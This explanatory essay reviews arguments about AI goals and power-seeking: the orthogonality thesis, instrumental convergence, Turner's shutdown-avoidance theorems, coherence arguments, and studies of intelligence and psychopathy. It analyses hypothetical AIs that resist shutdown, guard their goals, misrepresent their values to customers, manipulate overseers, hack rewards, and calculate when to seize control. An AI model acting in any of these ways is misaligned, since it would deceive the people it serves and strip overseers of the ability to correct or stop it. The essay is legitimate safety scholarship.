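Bostrom's argument supports only the claim that high intelligence could go with any goal. He notes that the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, not how easy they would be to build. It allows for a very intelligent system that is kind as readily as one that is ruthless, and he accepts that people might build a benevolent superintelligence through deliberate effort.

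Nick Bostrom adds that a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one whose goal is human welfare. This is a claim about engineering, separate from the claim that high intelligence can go with any goal. It is most plausible if programmers have to write the goal out by hand, since they can define pi in a line or two and nobody can do that for human welfare. It is less clear for an LLM, whose aims come from human writing and later training.

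The thesis also doesn't imply that intelligence and kindness are statistically unrelated. Suppose developers build 100 weak systems, 50 of them kind, and 100 strong systems, 90 of them kind. Every combination exists, just as the thesis allows. But 70% of all the systems are kind, so learning that a system is strong raises the chance that it is kind from 70% to 90%.

Myers and Everett make the same point about correlation in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026). They cite growing evidence that more capable current models tend to match human moral intuitions more closely, which they attribute largely to safety training. But they also write that, given the thesis, we should be unable to infer anything about an AI's goals from its intelligence. That doesn't follow from the thesis, and it conflicts with the correlation they describe.

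Their own experiments were about the opposite mistake. In nine studies with 3,895 participants, they found that people tend to infer an AI's morality from its intelligence. In two of the studies, participants rated an AI similar to current models and then read that a breakthrough had rapidly made it more intelligent. Afterward, they rated it as more moral, although the breakthrough had changed only its intelligence. They also saw it as more dangerous.

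A common argument that AIs will have bad goals by default is that most conceivable goals include no concern for people, so an AI's goal almost certainly won't either. Byrnes's point about random minds applies here, because the share of goals that are bad depends on the process that produces them. The orthogonality thesis supports his claim that a ruthless superintelligence is possible, but he needs his claims about reinforcement learning and search to argue that one is likely.

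*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) combines the thesis with the claim that agents with most possible goals tend to seek power. Together, these suggest the more modest conclusion that developers shouldn't be extremely confident, before releasing an agent, that it won't seek power.

Yudkowsky argued that AIs are not automatically nice, that AIs with many different goals would harm us as a side effect of pursuing them, and that AIs may become far more capable very quickly. He concluded that unfriendly AI is a critical problem. In a 2016 reply, the economist Bryan Caplan objected to the jump from possibility to probability.

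Caplan agreed with the first two steps but called "not automatically nice" a "flimsy reason to worry", because no creature or group, including humanity, is automatically nice. He thought the argument needed the stronger premise that AIs have "a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice". He found this plausible, but only because many governments would build such AIs on purpose.

Yudkowsky asked in the comments why Caplan wasn't more worried. He asked whether Caplan thought that a paperclip maximiser smarter than us would be harmless, that AI would never become much smarter than us, or that only governments were likely to build something so dangerous. Another reader pointed out that Caplan had already agreed that an AI could harm people without hating them, which seems to mean that developers could build a dangerous one by accident.

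Caplan was right that the argument needs a premise about probability. But once he accepted that many different goals lead to harm, he needed to give a reason to think that well-meaning developers would rarely produce one of those goals by mistake, and he didn't.

### Does the risk argument use two kinds of intelligence?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, raise a different problem. They set out the usual argument like this:

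1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses a risk to humanity's existence.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means *general intelligence*, the kind people have, which a superintelligence would have much more of. In the second, it means *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

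They then try using the same meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful. People can think about their goals and change them, so a machine with far more general intelligence should be able to ask whether making paperclips is worthwhile.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt that the machine would be dangerous. A chess program can play better than anyone alive without any information about the world beyond the board. To threaten people, it would have to reason about the world outside the game and realise, for instance, that it can't win if someone switches it off. They see no principled reason why a machine that could do this would never also ask whether some things matter more than winning.

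The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a superintelligent machine could have all of these thoughts. But to decide whether a different goal would be better, it needs a standard, and the standard it already has is its current goal. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips will therefore judge each goal by how many paperclips it would lead to, and its current goal will usually lead to the most.

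The shop agent makes the same calculation if it can choose its own w. Suppose w is 0 and it knows only the honest plan and the cheating plan. It predicts that raising w to 1 would make it trade honestly, cutting its profit from 130 to 100. It cares only about profit, so it leaves w at 0. It may understand exactly how cheating hurts its customers, but that doesn't give it a reason to care about them.

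This answers the objection that the argument depends on two meanings of intelligence. General intelligence may well include the ability to question one's goals, but that ability doesn't give a system better goals. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Dung similarly distinguishes understanding morality from wanting to act on it. A superintelligence might write better ethics papers than any human without wanting to follow their conclusions.

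Häggström admits that his reasoning is partly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligent machine can have a stable goal like making paperclips. That assumption would be false if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them would compel the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it, but doesn't rule it out.

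Philosophers disagree about parts of it. Dung cites a 2020 survey of specialists in metaethics (the study of what moral judgements are and whether they can be true). About 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards moral internalism. In its strong form, internalism holds that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something must have some motivation to do it.

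Dung argues that even strong internalism wouldn't protect us. A machine could tell us that killing is wrong and then kill everyone for their atoms. An internalist would conclude that the machine hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong, since it had no motivation to avoid killing. But that only changes how we describe the machine, and it could still kill us.

Häggström's reply also works best for an agent with one clear final goal. People often have several and aren't sure how to rank them, which he treats as a kind of confusion that makes us more flexible. A trained AI might be confused in the same way, and thinking about its goals could then change them. In that case, Müller and Cannon would be right that reflection matters, but they would still need to show that it leads to good goals. For example, an agent torn between profit and honesty might think hard about the conflict and choose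 profit.

Häggström's argument that a superintelligence could have a terrible goal is therefore stronger than Müller and Cannon's argument against it. He concludes only that the risk is above zero, and his personal estimate of roughly 10% over the next hundred years comes from arguments he makes elsewhere. Müller and Cannon accept that they may be wrong, and that badly designed or misused AI could do very serious damage even if it had only instrumental intelligence.

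### Agents that gain by changing their goals

Häggström allows some exceptions to the rule that an agent will keep its goal. In one of his examples, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. The captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the maximiser agrees, but will destroy it and every paperclip the captor comes across if it refuses. The maximiser calculates that agreeing will lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

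He had already explored such cases with two colleagues. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an AI may gain by changing what it wants if others can see the change. (A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them.) They imagine an AI that promises to reward Alice if she treats it well. Once she has done so, it has no reason to reward her, and if she expects this, she won't treat it well. If the AI visibly changed itself so that it hated breaking promises, she could trust it, and both would be better off.

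The shop agent could be in the same position. Suppose customers can see its w and will avoid any shop that would cheat them. At w = 0, it has no customers and makes nothing. At w = 1, it trades honestly and makes 100, so an agent that cares only about profit will raise w to 1. From then on, it will give up some profit to avoid harm. But if customers can't see w, the agent does best by keeping w at 0, claiming it is 1, and making 130 by cheating.

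Miller and colleagues conclude that these cases contradict a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. In the shop where customers can read w, an agent that can rewrite itself and is intelligent enough to see the advantage won't stay at w = 0, though a less intelligent one might. The cases don't contradict a weak version, which says only that almost every combination of goal and intelligence is possible in some environment.

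An AI that is by far the most powerful agent doesn't need anyone's trust, so Miller and colleagues expect it to keep its original goals. If it has to deal with a few other powerful agents, it will probably change its goals somewhat. If it has to compete with many equals to survive, it may give up nearly all of its original goals for ones that help it influence the others.

An AI can become less ruthless because it depends on others who can inspect its goals. The same pressure could also make it vengeful, since a visible desire for revenge makes its threats more believable. People would lose the protection this dependence gives them if an AI became powerful enough to ignore them.

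### Does intelligence bring values with it?

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), Heylighen challenges the separation of intelligence and goals more directly, arguing that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden". Animals evolved the ability to perceive and reason because it helped them survive, and what they notice depends on what matters to them. A bitter taste, for instance, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. The taste is both a prediction about the berry and a judgement that eating it would be bad.

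Heylighen thinks any intelligence that has to cope with the real world needs values of some kind, because it can't consider every possibility. If a chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are about 4 × 10^88 possible sequences. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10^2000 forms. No computer could check them all, so an intelligent system needs some way to tell which possibilities are worth considering.

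In his view, LLMs solve this problem by learning from people what is relevant, and they learn human values along with it. If asked to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, an LLM will suggest sensible manufacturing methods. It won't suggest using human bodies as raw material, because almost nothing in its training makes that a plausible continuation. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to LLMs.

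But a system can know what is relevant to its goal without being kind. Chess programs beat the best human players without examining 10^88 sequences. They are very good at recognizing promising positions, and they judge positions only by how much they help to win the game. The shop agent at w = 0 would also need to know which plans were worth considering, and being able to spot gullible customers would help it.

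Heylighen says that natural selection promotes selfishness and a drive for dominance. He thinks today's AI lacks these traits because developers select it for usefulness, but he warns that AI agents able to copy themselves and evolve independently could develop values that conflict with ours. If so, an intelligent system can have dangerous values, and the risk depends on which values a particular process produces.

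Heylighen's argument about LLMs is more useful as a claim about what imitation makes likely, and he and Byrnes largely agree on that. But which text is plausible depends on the context, and the next page of a crime novel may contain a murder plan. Heylighen expects LLMs to give ethical answers by default, with further training making them more reliable. Myers and Everett attribute ethical answers much more to safety training, and say that capable models without it don't show the same moral alignment.

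Other kinds of training may separate skill from values more sharply. Dung points out that RL can make a system very good at earning almost any reward, including a badly chosen one. Heylighen agrees that forcing an LLM to maximise a single measure would encourage reward hacking, but thinks it would also make the LLM less creative and intelligent.

The philosopher Peter Railton, whose view Dung discusses, suggests a weaker link between intelligence and morality. He thinks learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If so, it might be hard to remove an AI's moral sensitivity without damaging its general problem-solving. A ruthless superintelligence would still be possible but might be unlikely. Dung's distinction between understanding and wanting is a problem for this view too, since a con artist can be highly sensitive to other people's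 feelings and use that sensitivity to exploit them.

Dung leaves open whether as many kinds of reward can train broad, real-world ability as can train skill at a game. A system rewarded only for finished paperclips might get rewards too rarely to learn physics, law and negotiation. If only certain rewards can teach all of this, that would limit which goals a highly capable trained system could have. Such a system still might not be kind, because it could learn a great deal from rewards for earning money, winning lawsuits and designing machines without ever being rewarded for caring about anyone.

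## What arguments and theorems about power-seeking assume about goals

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that a chess-playing robot would be dangerous, even though its goal seems harmless, unless its designers were very careful. It would resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources "without regard for anyone else's safety". It would do these things without being programmed to, because they would help it play more good chess.

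Omohundro expected most advanced AI systems to improve themselves, protect themselves, guard their goals against change and gather resources. He called these tendencies "drives" and thought they would be present unless designers explicitly counteracted them. He later summed up the case for self-protection in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016): a robot that wants to play good chess, and can't play while it is off, should try to stay on. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) argues that such a robot would resist a change that made it play checkers too, because it would then play less chess. But a system that had become very poor, for example, might let a marketer pay it to change its goals.

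Bostrom called the general idea *instrumental convergence*. Certain means would help an agent reach many different final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People file their tax returns to avoid trouble, without feeling any urge to do so. He also limited the argument for self-preservation to goals that extend "some way into the future". Software that can copy itself may not need any particular copy to survive, as long as something goes on pursuing the goal.

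Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the set of moves its designers told it to search. More computing power would give it better moves, but it still wouldn't look for ways to stop someone from unplugging it. This is true of ordinary chess programs, but the goal of Omohundro's robot is about the world, including whether the robot will still exist to play future games.

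Omohundro also has to assume that the robot cares only about chess. Resources would help it play, but that alone doesn't explain why it would disregard people's safety in the process of getting them. Like the shop agent at w = 0, it does so because nothing in its goal counts against harming people.

### From useful to catastrophic

Bostrom's definition goes straight from what would help an agent to what the agent is likely to do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

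- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power.
- They would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose power.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people pursue money to some extent, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to take over the world. Showing that power is useful therefore doesn't establish that an agent would disempower humanity to get it.

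Gallow makes a similar point about costs in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire might help Gallow do many things, but becoming one wouldn't be worth the time. Some people reply that a superintelligence could get resources at little cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about the agent's desires. Gallow is right about costs, but a more capable agent would be more likely to succeed, whatever it wanted.

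To get from ordinary power-seeking to catastrophe, people often argue that developers will build misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals we wouldn't want it to have. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but not a threat to humanity. Catastrophe would require much worse misalignment. For example, the AI might care far too little about people losing power, or value something else so much that an achievable amount of it would outweigh that loss.

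Even if the error in the AI's goal is small, a large enough gain can outweigh the loss. The shop agent at w = 1 turned down the cheating plan but accepted the more profitable third plan. But if its score for profit had levelled off at 100, neither plan could have beaten honest trading. So whether a small error in an AI's goals could lead to a catastrophe depends on how much the AI still has to gain.

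Thorstad accepts that training sometimes produces goals nobody intended. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. But he points out that these were simple systems, and he doesn't think any known example comes close to misalignment that would lead to a catastrophe.

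Thorstad also expects more capable systems to understand what we mean. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to test its drugs. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence with that goal. It suggested sensible strategies and refused to infect anyone.

This is some evidence that developers won't have to spell out every exception to a goal. But Thorstad asked about an imaginary situation, and the answer mostly shows that the model could identify what was wrong with the plan. As Dung argued, a system can understand morality without wanting to act on it. Thorstad has shown that the usual argument leaves out a step, but he leaves open whether developers will avoid severe misalignment.

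### A theorem about staying on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to replace intuitions about power with a proof. They used a *Markov decision process*, a model with states, actions that move an agent between them, and a reward for each state. They asked which actions the best *policy* (a rule for choosing an action in every state) would select under different reward functions.

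Suppose a robot can either switch itself off, which puts it in the state Off forever, or stay on and enter a hallway. From the hallway it chooses the kitchen or the garden and then remains there forever. Its goal is the highest average reward in the long run, so its brief visit to the hallway doesn't matter.

If we draw the rewards for Off, the kitchen and the garden independently from the same continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and each of the three has a one in three chance of having the highest reward. Staying on leads to two of them, so it is best two times in three. If staying on led to 1,000 final states instead of two, Off would be best only one time in 1,001.

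The authors define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In their formula, an agent in state s has

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and V(s) is the highest total reward the agent can collect starting from s. The average is over possible reward functions. The discount factor γ is the number a reward is multiplied by for each step it is delayed. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change where it already is, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

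If rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the power of Off is 1/2, the average of one draw. The power of the hallway is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. The hallway gives the robot more power because from there the robot can choose whichever room has the higher reward.

The theorem doesn't need random draws. It holds for any reward function and concerns all the ways of shuffling its rewards among the states. If the rewards are 3 for Off, 2 for the kitchen and 1 for the garden, there are six shuffles. Off gets the 3 in two of them, so staying on is best in the other four. Whatever the rewards are, Off can't be best in more shuffles than staying on, because swapping Off's reward with the kitchen's pairs each shuffle that makes Off best with a different one that makes staying on best.

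Turner and colleagues proved that in every model where one set of long-run possibilities contains a copy of another, apart from the names of the states, at least as many ways of shuffling rewards among states favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Because shutdown usually leads to a single state that the agent can't leave, they concluded that the best policies tend to avoid it. In their Pac-Man example, dying ends the game, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) strengthened the result. In one of the earlier paper's small examples, it raised the share of shuffles that favour avoiding shutdown from at least half to at least three-quarters.

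The result depends on how far ahead the robot looks. If it cares only about its next reward, it compares Off with the hallway and ignores the rooms beyond. The two are then equally likely to offer the higher reward, so the tendency to stay on disappears, even though the robot would still have more power in the hallway.

Even for a far-sighted agent, the route to more power isn't always the best one. In an example from the paper, one route leads to a place with three possible final states, and a more direct route leads to a place with only two of them. The first place gives the agent more power (3/4 compared with 2/3), but the agent needs to go there only if the third state is the best, which happens one time in three. Otherwise, the direct route reaches the best state sooner.

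### Why a count of rewards is not a forecast

The figure of two in three comes from counting every assignment of rewards as equally likely, but developers don't assign rewards at random. If they trained ten robots and nine learned to value Off most when asked to stop, those nine would switch off and the theorem would still be true. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some shuffles are more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify good rewards. They add that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

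Thorstad illustrates the problem with a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing, blackmailing or murdering her. He values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four outcomes, and 18 of them make one of the crimes his favourite option. But his upbringing and his capacity for moral learning made some of those assignments far less likely than others, so the count doesn't mean that he has a 75% chance of committing a crime, or that he was lucky to end up with decent values.

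The count also depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can never leave, where it only does something harmless like counting sheep. If Dreamland had 98 final states, our robot would have 100 to choose from, and the best one would be in Dreamland 98% of the time. By the same reasoning, most robots should go there voluntarily, which would be an easy way to make them safe.

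A sensible robot would probably treat all those states as much the same. If so, we can learn little about what it will do by counting states, even when shutdown is a single state. Dreamland is a good objection to predicting behaviour by counting. It is less of a problem for Omohundro's original argument, because a robot that wants to play chess has no reason to seek out those states.

A trained system's goals can also differ from its reward function. Turner and colleagues added a footnote to a later version of their paper, saying that they assume rewards reasonably describe a trained agent's goals. This assumption is sometimes roughly true, as in chess with a reward only for winning, and sometimes false. In May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an earlier blog post about the result. He wrote that the post was correct in its narrow technical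 claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of what rewards do in RL.

The best policy may also differ from anything training produces. Turner and Tadepalli therefore considered other ways of making decisions, including random choice and choices based on learning. They found similar tendencies wherever changing the agent's objective can redirect its choices. Clark (2026) writes in *The Veto Variable* that Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár came closer to modeling trained systems in 2023. They assumed that an agent learns one of the goals consistent with its training, and argued that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

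That approach is more realistic, because training can leave more than one goal possible, as with the agent that might have learned to seek either doors or red things. But to use it to make a forecast, we would still need to know how likely training is to produce each of those goals.

An agent may tend to avoid shutdown without tending to disempower people. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted agents would gather resources at others' expense, and they say they don't yet understand when power-seeking harms other agents. An agent could seek power, as they define it, in order to save the whales.

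### Random desires

Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligence, called Sia, gets its desires at random. Sia gives every possible course of history a score, and no course is likely to score higher than any other. Gallow then asks what Sia would probably do.

Suppose an agent called Sia has random desires. In a single decision between two actions, each is equally likely to be the better one for Sia. With three actions, each has at least a 25% chance of being the best, so none has more than a 50% chance. Random desires therefore don't make any action close to certain in either case. Sia's desires can also be about the actions themselves, not only their results. If Sia wants to calculate digits of pi, it might prefer not to stop to turn humanity into computers.

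Gallow does find three biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. In many decisions, it is also more likely to keep its current desires, because a Sia with different desires might choose something it now dislikes. And it tends to choose actions that allow more choices later. Suppose someone offers Sia five prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. The first prize is the best only one time in five, so Sia usually waits, for the same reason that our robot stays on.

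But a bias towards having more choices isn't a bias towards survival. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it plays and survives, it gets the same choice again. Most of the possible plans begin with playing, because the safe option ends the game, while playing can lead to further rounds in which the plans differ. If Sia picks a plan and sticks to it, it is much more likely to play than to choose safety.

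It also isn't obvious that killing everyone would leave Sia with more choices, since other agents force Sia to make decisions. Gallow warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to choose a number up to a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't choose either.

The bias towards keeping one's desires comes closest to matching an item on Bostrom's list. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes even this, arguing that an agent that drops a goal isn't neglecting a goal it still has. That may show that dropping a goal isn't irrational, but an agent that judges its future by its present goal, as Häggström's paperclip maximiser does, will still usually try to keep that goal.

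Christian Tarsney partly defends instrumental convergence in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He measures an agent's power by the range of results it can bring about, including results it can only make more or less likely. If one position offers everything another does and something more, an agent with random goals will more likely than not choose the first. If the first position extends the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is virtually certain to choose it and would accept some risk to get there.

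Tarsney assumes that agents care only about final outcomes. Survival then rarely makes an agent worse off, because a surviving agent could do nothing and get roughly the same outcome as if it had been destroyed. Gallow allows agents to care about how they reach an outcome, so an agent that survives and does nothing may be worse off by its own standards than one that is destroyed. The two results are therefore compatible, and an AI's goals determine which applies to it.

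Most real choices involve giving something up, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of every position by power can also predict what agents with random goals will choose. Suppose there are three outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving an even chance of the other two. In another, it can give one outcome a 3/5 chance and each of the others a 1/5 chance.

| Agent's scores for the three outcomes | Ruling one out | Making one likelier |
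|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 (easy to please) | 1 | 4/5 |
| 1, 0, 0 (hard to please) | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The easy-to-please agent prefers the first position and the hard-to-please agent prefers the second, so we can't say which position an agent would choose without knowing which kind it is.

This matters less when one option is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position can be better for an agent that cares only about outcomes, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects the argument to be more predictive for AIs that have a good chance of gaining such power than for AIs in a world of many powerful rivals. He adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough reason to worry.

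He has a strong case for taking the risk seriously if we know nothing about an AI's goals. But we usually know something about how developers trained it, and he leaves open whether that training will give it goals that make it reluctant to seek power.

### Coherence and the rock

Most of these results assume that an AI acts as if it were maximising something, although Turner and Tadepalli's result also covers some agents that don't. Coherence arguments are meant to show that any highly capable agent will act this way. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny to swap a drink for one it prefers. If it starts with tea, it will pay to switch to cocoa, then to coffee, then back to tea, and will have lost three pence.

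Yudkowsky and others have argued that training or competition would weed out agents that lose in this way, leaving agents that maximise expected utility. Such agents score every outcome and choose the action with the highest average score. Tarsney assumes that his agents maximise expected utility but is sceptical of this argument.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley criticised the coherence argument in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023). The standard theorems about expected utility assume that an agent's preferences are complete, meaning that it either prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley argues that an agent with incomplete preferences can still avoid sure losses.

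Suppose an agent can't rank a holiday in Rome against a holiday in Paris, but prefers Paris with free breakfast to Paris without it. It might swap Paris with breakfast for Rome, and then Rome for Paris without breakfast, which leaves it worse off. But it can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up Paris with breakfast, it will refuse Paris without it. This rule protects the agent from being led into a sure loss without requiring it to decide which city it prefers.

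Incomplete preferences could be useful for safety. Thornley has proposed building AIs that have no preference between an earlier shutdown and a later one, so that they wouldn't give anything up to change when it happens. Clark accepts that the argument that an AI has reason to resist human control doesn't apply to agents with incomplete preferences of this kind.

Rohin Shah, who also worked on the theorem about shutdown, raised a different objection in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). An agent can have preferences about everything that happens, including its own actions. For any behaviour, we can therefore write a utility function that gives 1 to the history in which the agent behaves exactly that way and 0 to every other history, and the agent maximizes that function.

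Even a rock can be described as perfectly maximising a utility function. One such function gives 1 to every history in which the rock stays where it is and 0 to the rest. If someone kicks the rock, we can change the function to favour moving when kicked. The rock never does worse than it could by the function we assign it, but it has no capability, doesn't search for anything and doesn't try to stop people from moving it.

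The agent that paid for three swaps is coherent in this sense too, if it wants to keep swapping drinks. We think it has lost something because we assume it cares about the drinks and the money. So we can use the argument about sure losses to predict how an agent will behave only once we know what kind of thing it wants. Developers may well build AIs that want particular results in the world, because such AIs are useful, but coherence alone doesn't guarantee that an AI will want them.

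### What a system needs besides capability

Suppose that, measured by its own goal, an AI would score 60 for doing its ordinary work, 100 for taking control of the world, and 0 for trying to take control and failing. If the chance of success is p, its expected score from trying is 100p, so it will try only if p is above 60%.

This calculation assumes that the AI has aims about later outcomes in the world. An AI that cares only about giving a good answer to the current question does not value what control would bring later.

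To seek control, the AI also needs a long time horizon. Suppose taking control would take ten years, while its ordinary work produces results immediately. If the AI halves the value of a result for each year it has to wait, control is worth about 0.1 to it now, and it won't try even if success is certain. If it reduces the value by 1% for each year instead, control is worth about 90, and it will try if its probability of success, p, is above about 66%.

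Even a far-sighted AI may care too much about other people to try. In the case with no delay, suppose the harm to people takes 20 points off its score for success. It will then try only if p is above 75%. If the harm takes off 45 points, success is worth only 55, and the AI will always prefer its ordinary work.

An AI that cares about people's welfare may still not respect their decisions. Clark argues that an AI whose goal is to make people happy would have no reason to wipe them out, but might have a reason to stop them from overriding it. It could do this by manipulating the few people who can shut it down. If a thousand people in a population of eight billion had that power, an AI that added up everyone's welfare would give theirs very little weight. The argument doesn't apply to an AI that is unsure about its goal or expects human corrections to help it, because that AI has a reason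 to want oversight.

A side constraint against taking control would stop the AI whatever the value of p. Thorstad's reluctance to rob banks isn't quite such a constraint, since he says he sometimes bends his scruples. The constraint would also have to cover the method the AI might use. A rule against injuring people wouldn't stop it from gaining control by persuading its overseers never to intervene.

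Finally, the AI needs a high enough chance of success, and how high depends on what it would give up by trying. If its ordinary work earned only 5, it would try to take control at any chance above 5%. Capability matters most directly here, because it affects the chance of success. With the original scores, an AI that has a 30% chance of taking control will carry on with its ordinary work. If it becomes capable enough to have a 70% chance, it will try, although its goal hasn't changed.

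## People as evidence: intelligence, restraint and psychopathy

Humans meet most of the conditions for seeking power at others' expense. They have aims about the world, plan years ahead, and sometimes have a good chance of getting away with it. They have also invented science and built companies and governments, yet most aren't ruthless. So at least one kind of mind can combine great capability with restraint.

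This shows that the combination is possible, but not how likely it is in a machine. In the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes calls the human example highly suggestive but not airtight. He says becoming a nice human might require growing up with a human body, in a human community, at human speed, which developers couldn't feasibly arrange for an AI.

### Are clever people more ruthless?

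Psychologists call psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people for gain) the "dark triad". O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection*, pooled earlier studies to see whether people with these traits tend to be unusually clever, or unusually dull and manipulative to make up for it. They found almost no relation between the traits and intelligence, and wrote that people with dark traits are "neither brute dullards nor evil geniuses on average". The participants were ordinary working adults, according to Longwood University, where one of the researchers taught. Forty of the studies came from the United States and the rest from Canada, Germany and Malaysia.

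*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022), a newer meta-analysis of 143 studies, found much the same. *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019) looked at psychopathy alone, using more than 100 effect sizes, and divided it into parts. Clearer Thinking, which publishes psychological tests, summarised the two dark triad reviews and added its own results from 701 people.

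| Source | Trait | Correlation with intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| O'Boyle and colleagues | the three dark triad traits | −0.05 to 0.03 |
| Michels | the three dark triad traits | −0.06 to 0.08 |
| Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues | psychopathy: charm, deceit and manipulation | 0.14 |
| Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues | psychopathy: lack of feeling for others | −0.16 |
| Clearer Thinking | Machiavellianism | −0.02 |
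| Clearer Thinking | narcissism | −0.20 |
| Clearer Thinking | sadism | −0.24 |

A correlation of 1 or −1 would mean that either measure predicts the other perfectly, and 0 means no straight-line relation. A correlation of −0.16 is too weak to identify callous people from their test scores. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 45% of people in the cleverer half of the population are also in the more callous half, compared with 55% of the less clever half.

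The two parts of psychopathy in the table tend to relate to intelligence in opposite directions, which a single overall score would hide. Early theorists had linked psychopathy to high intelligence, but Kavish, Bergstrøm and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the Association Between Childhood Cognitive Ability and Psychopathic Traits*, note that overall scores go with slightly lower intelligence. In *Clarifying the Relationship between Psychopathy and Intelligence* (2020), a study of 253 people outside institutions, the more manipulative participants had larger vocabularies, while the more egocentric ones had smaller vocabularies and did worse at abstract puzzles. Verbal skill would plausibly help someone manipulate people without making them care less about others.

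These numbers are somewhat uncertain. O'Boyle and colleagues found that the relation varied somewhat with the participants' age and sex, the kind of sample and the intelligence test. Much of this research also relies on self-reports, and clever manipulators might describe themselves flatteringly. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence makes people much more or much less ruthless.

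### Cooperation from concern or from calculation

In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), the economists Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos observed how people behave rather than relying on personality tests. They divided participants by their scores on a reasoning test and had each group play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying a partner who cooperates, but both do badly if both betray. After each round, chance decided whether the pair would play another.

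Both groups started out cooperating at similar rates. Over time, cooperation became almost universal among the higher scorers and declined among the lower scorers. But when the experimenters reduced the chance of another round, the difference between the groups disappeared.

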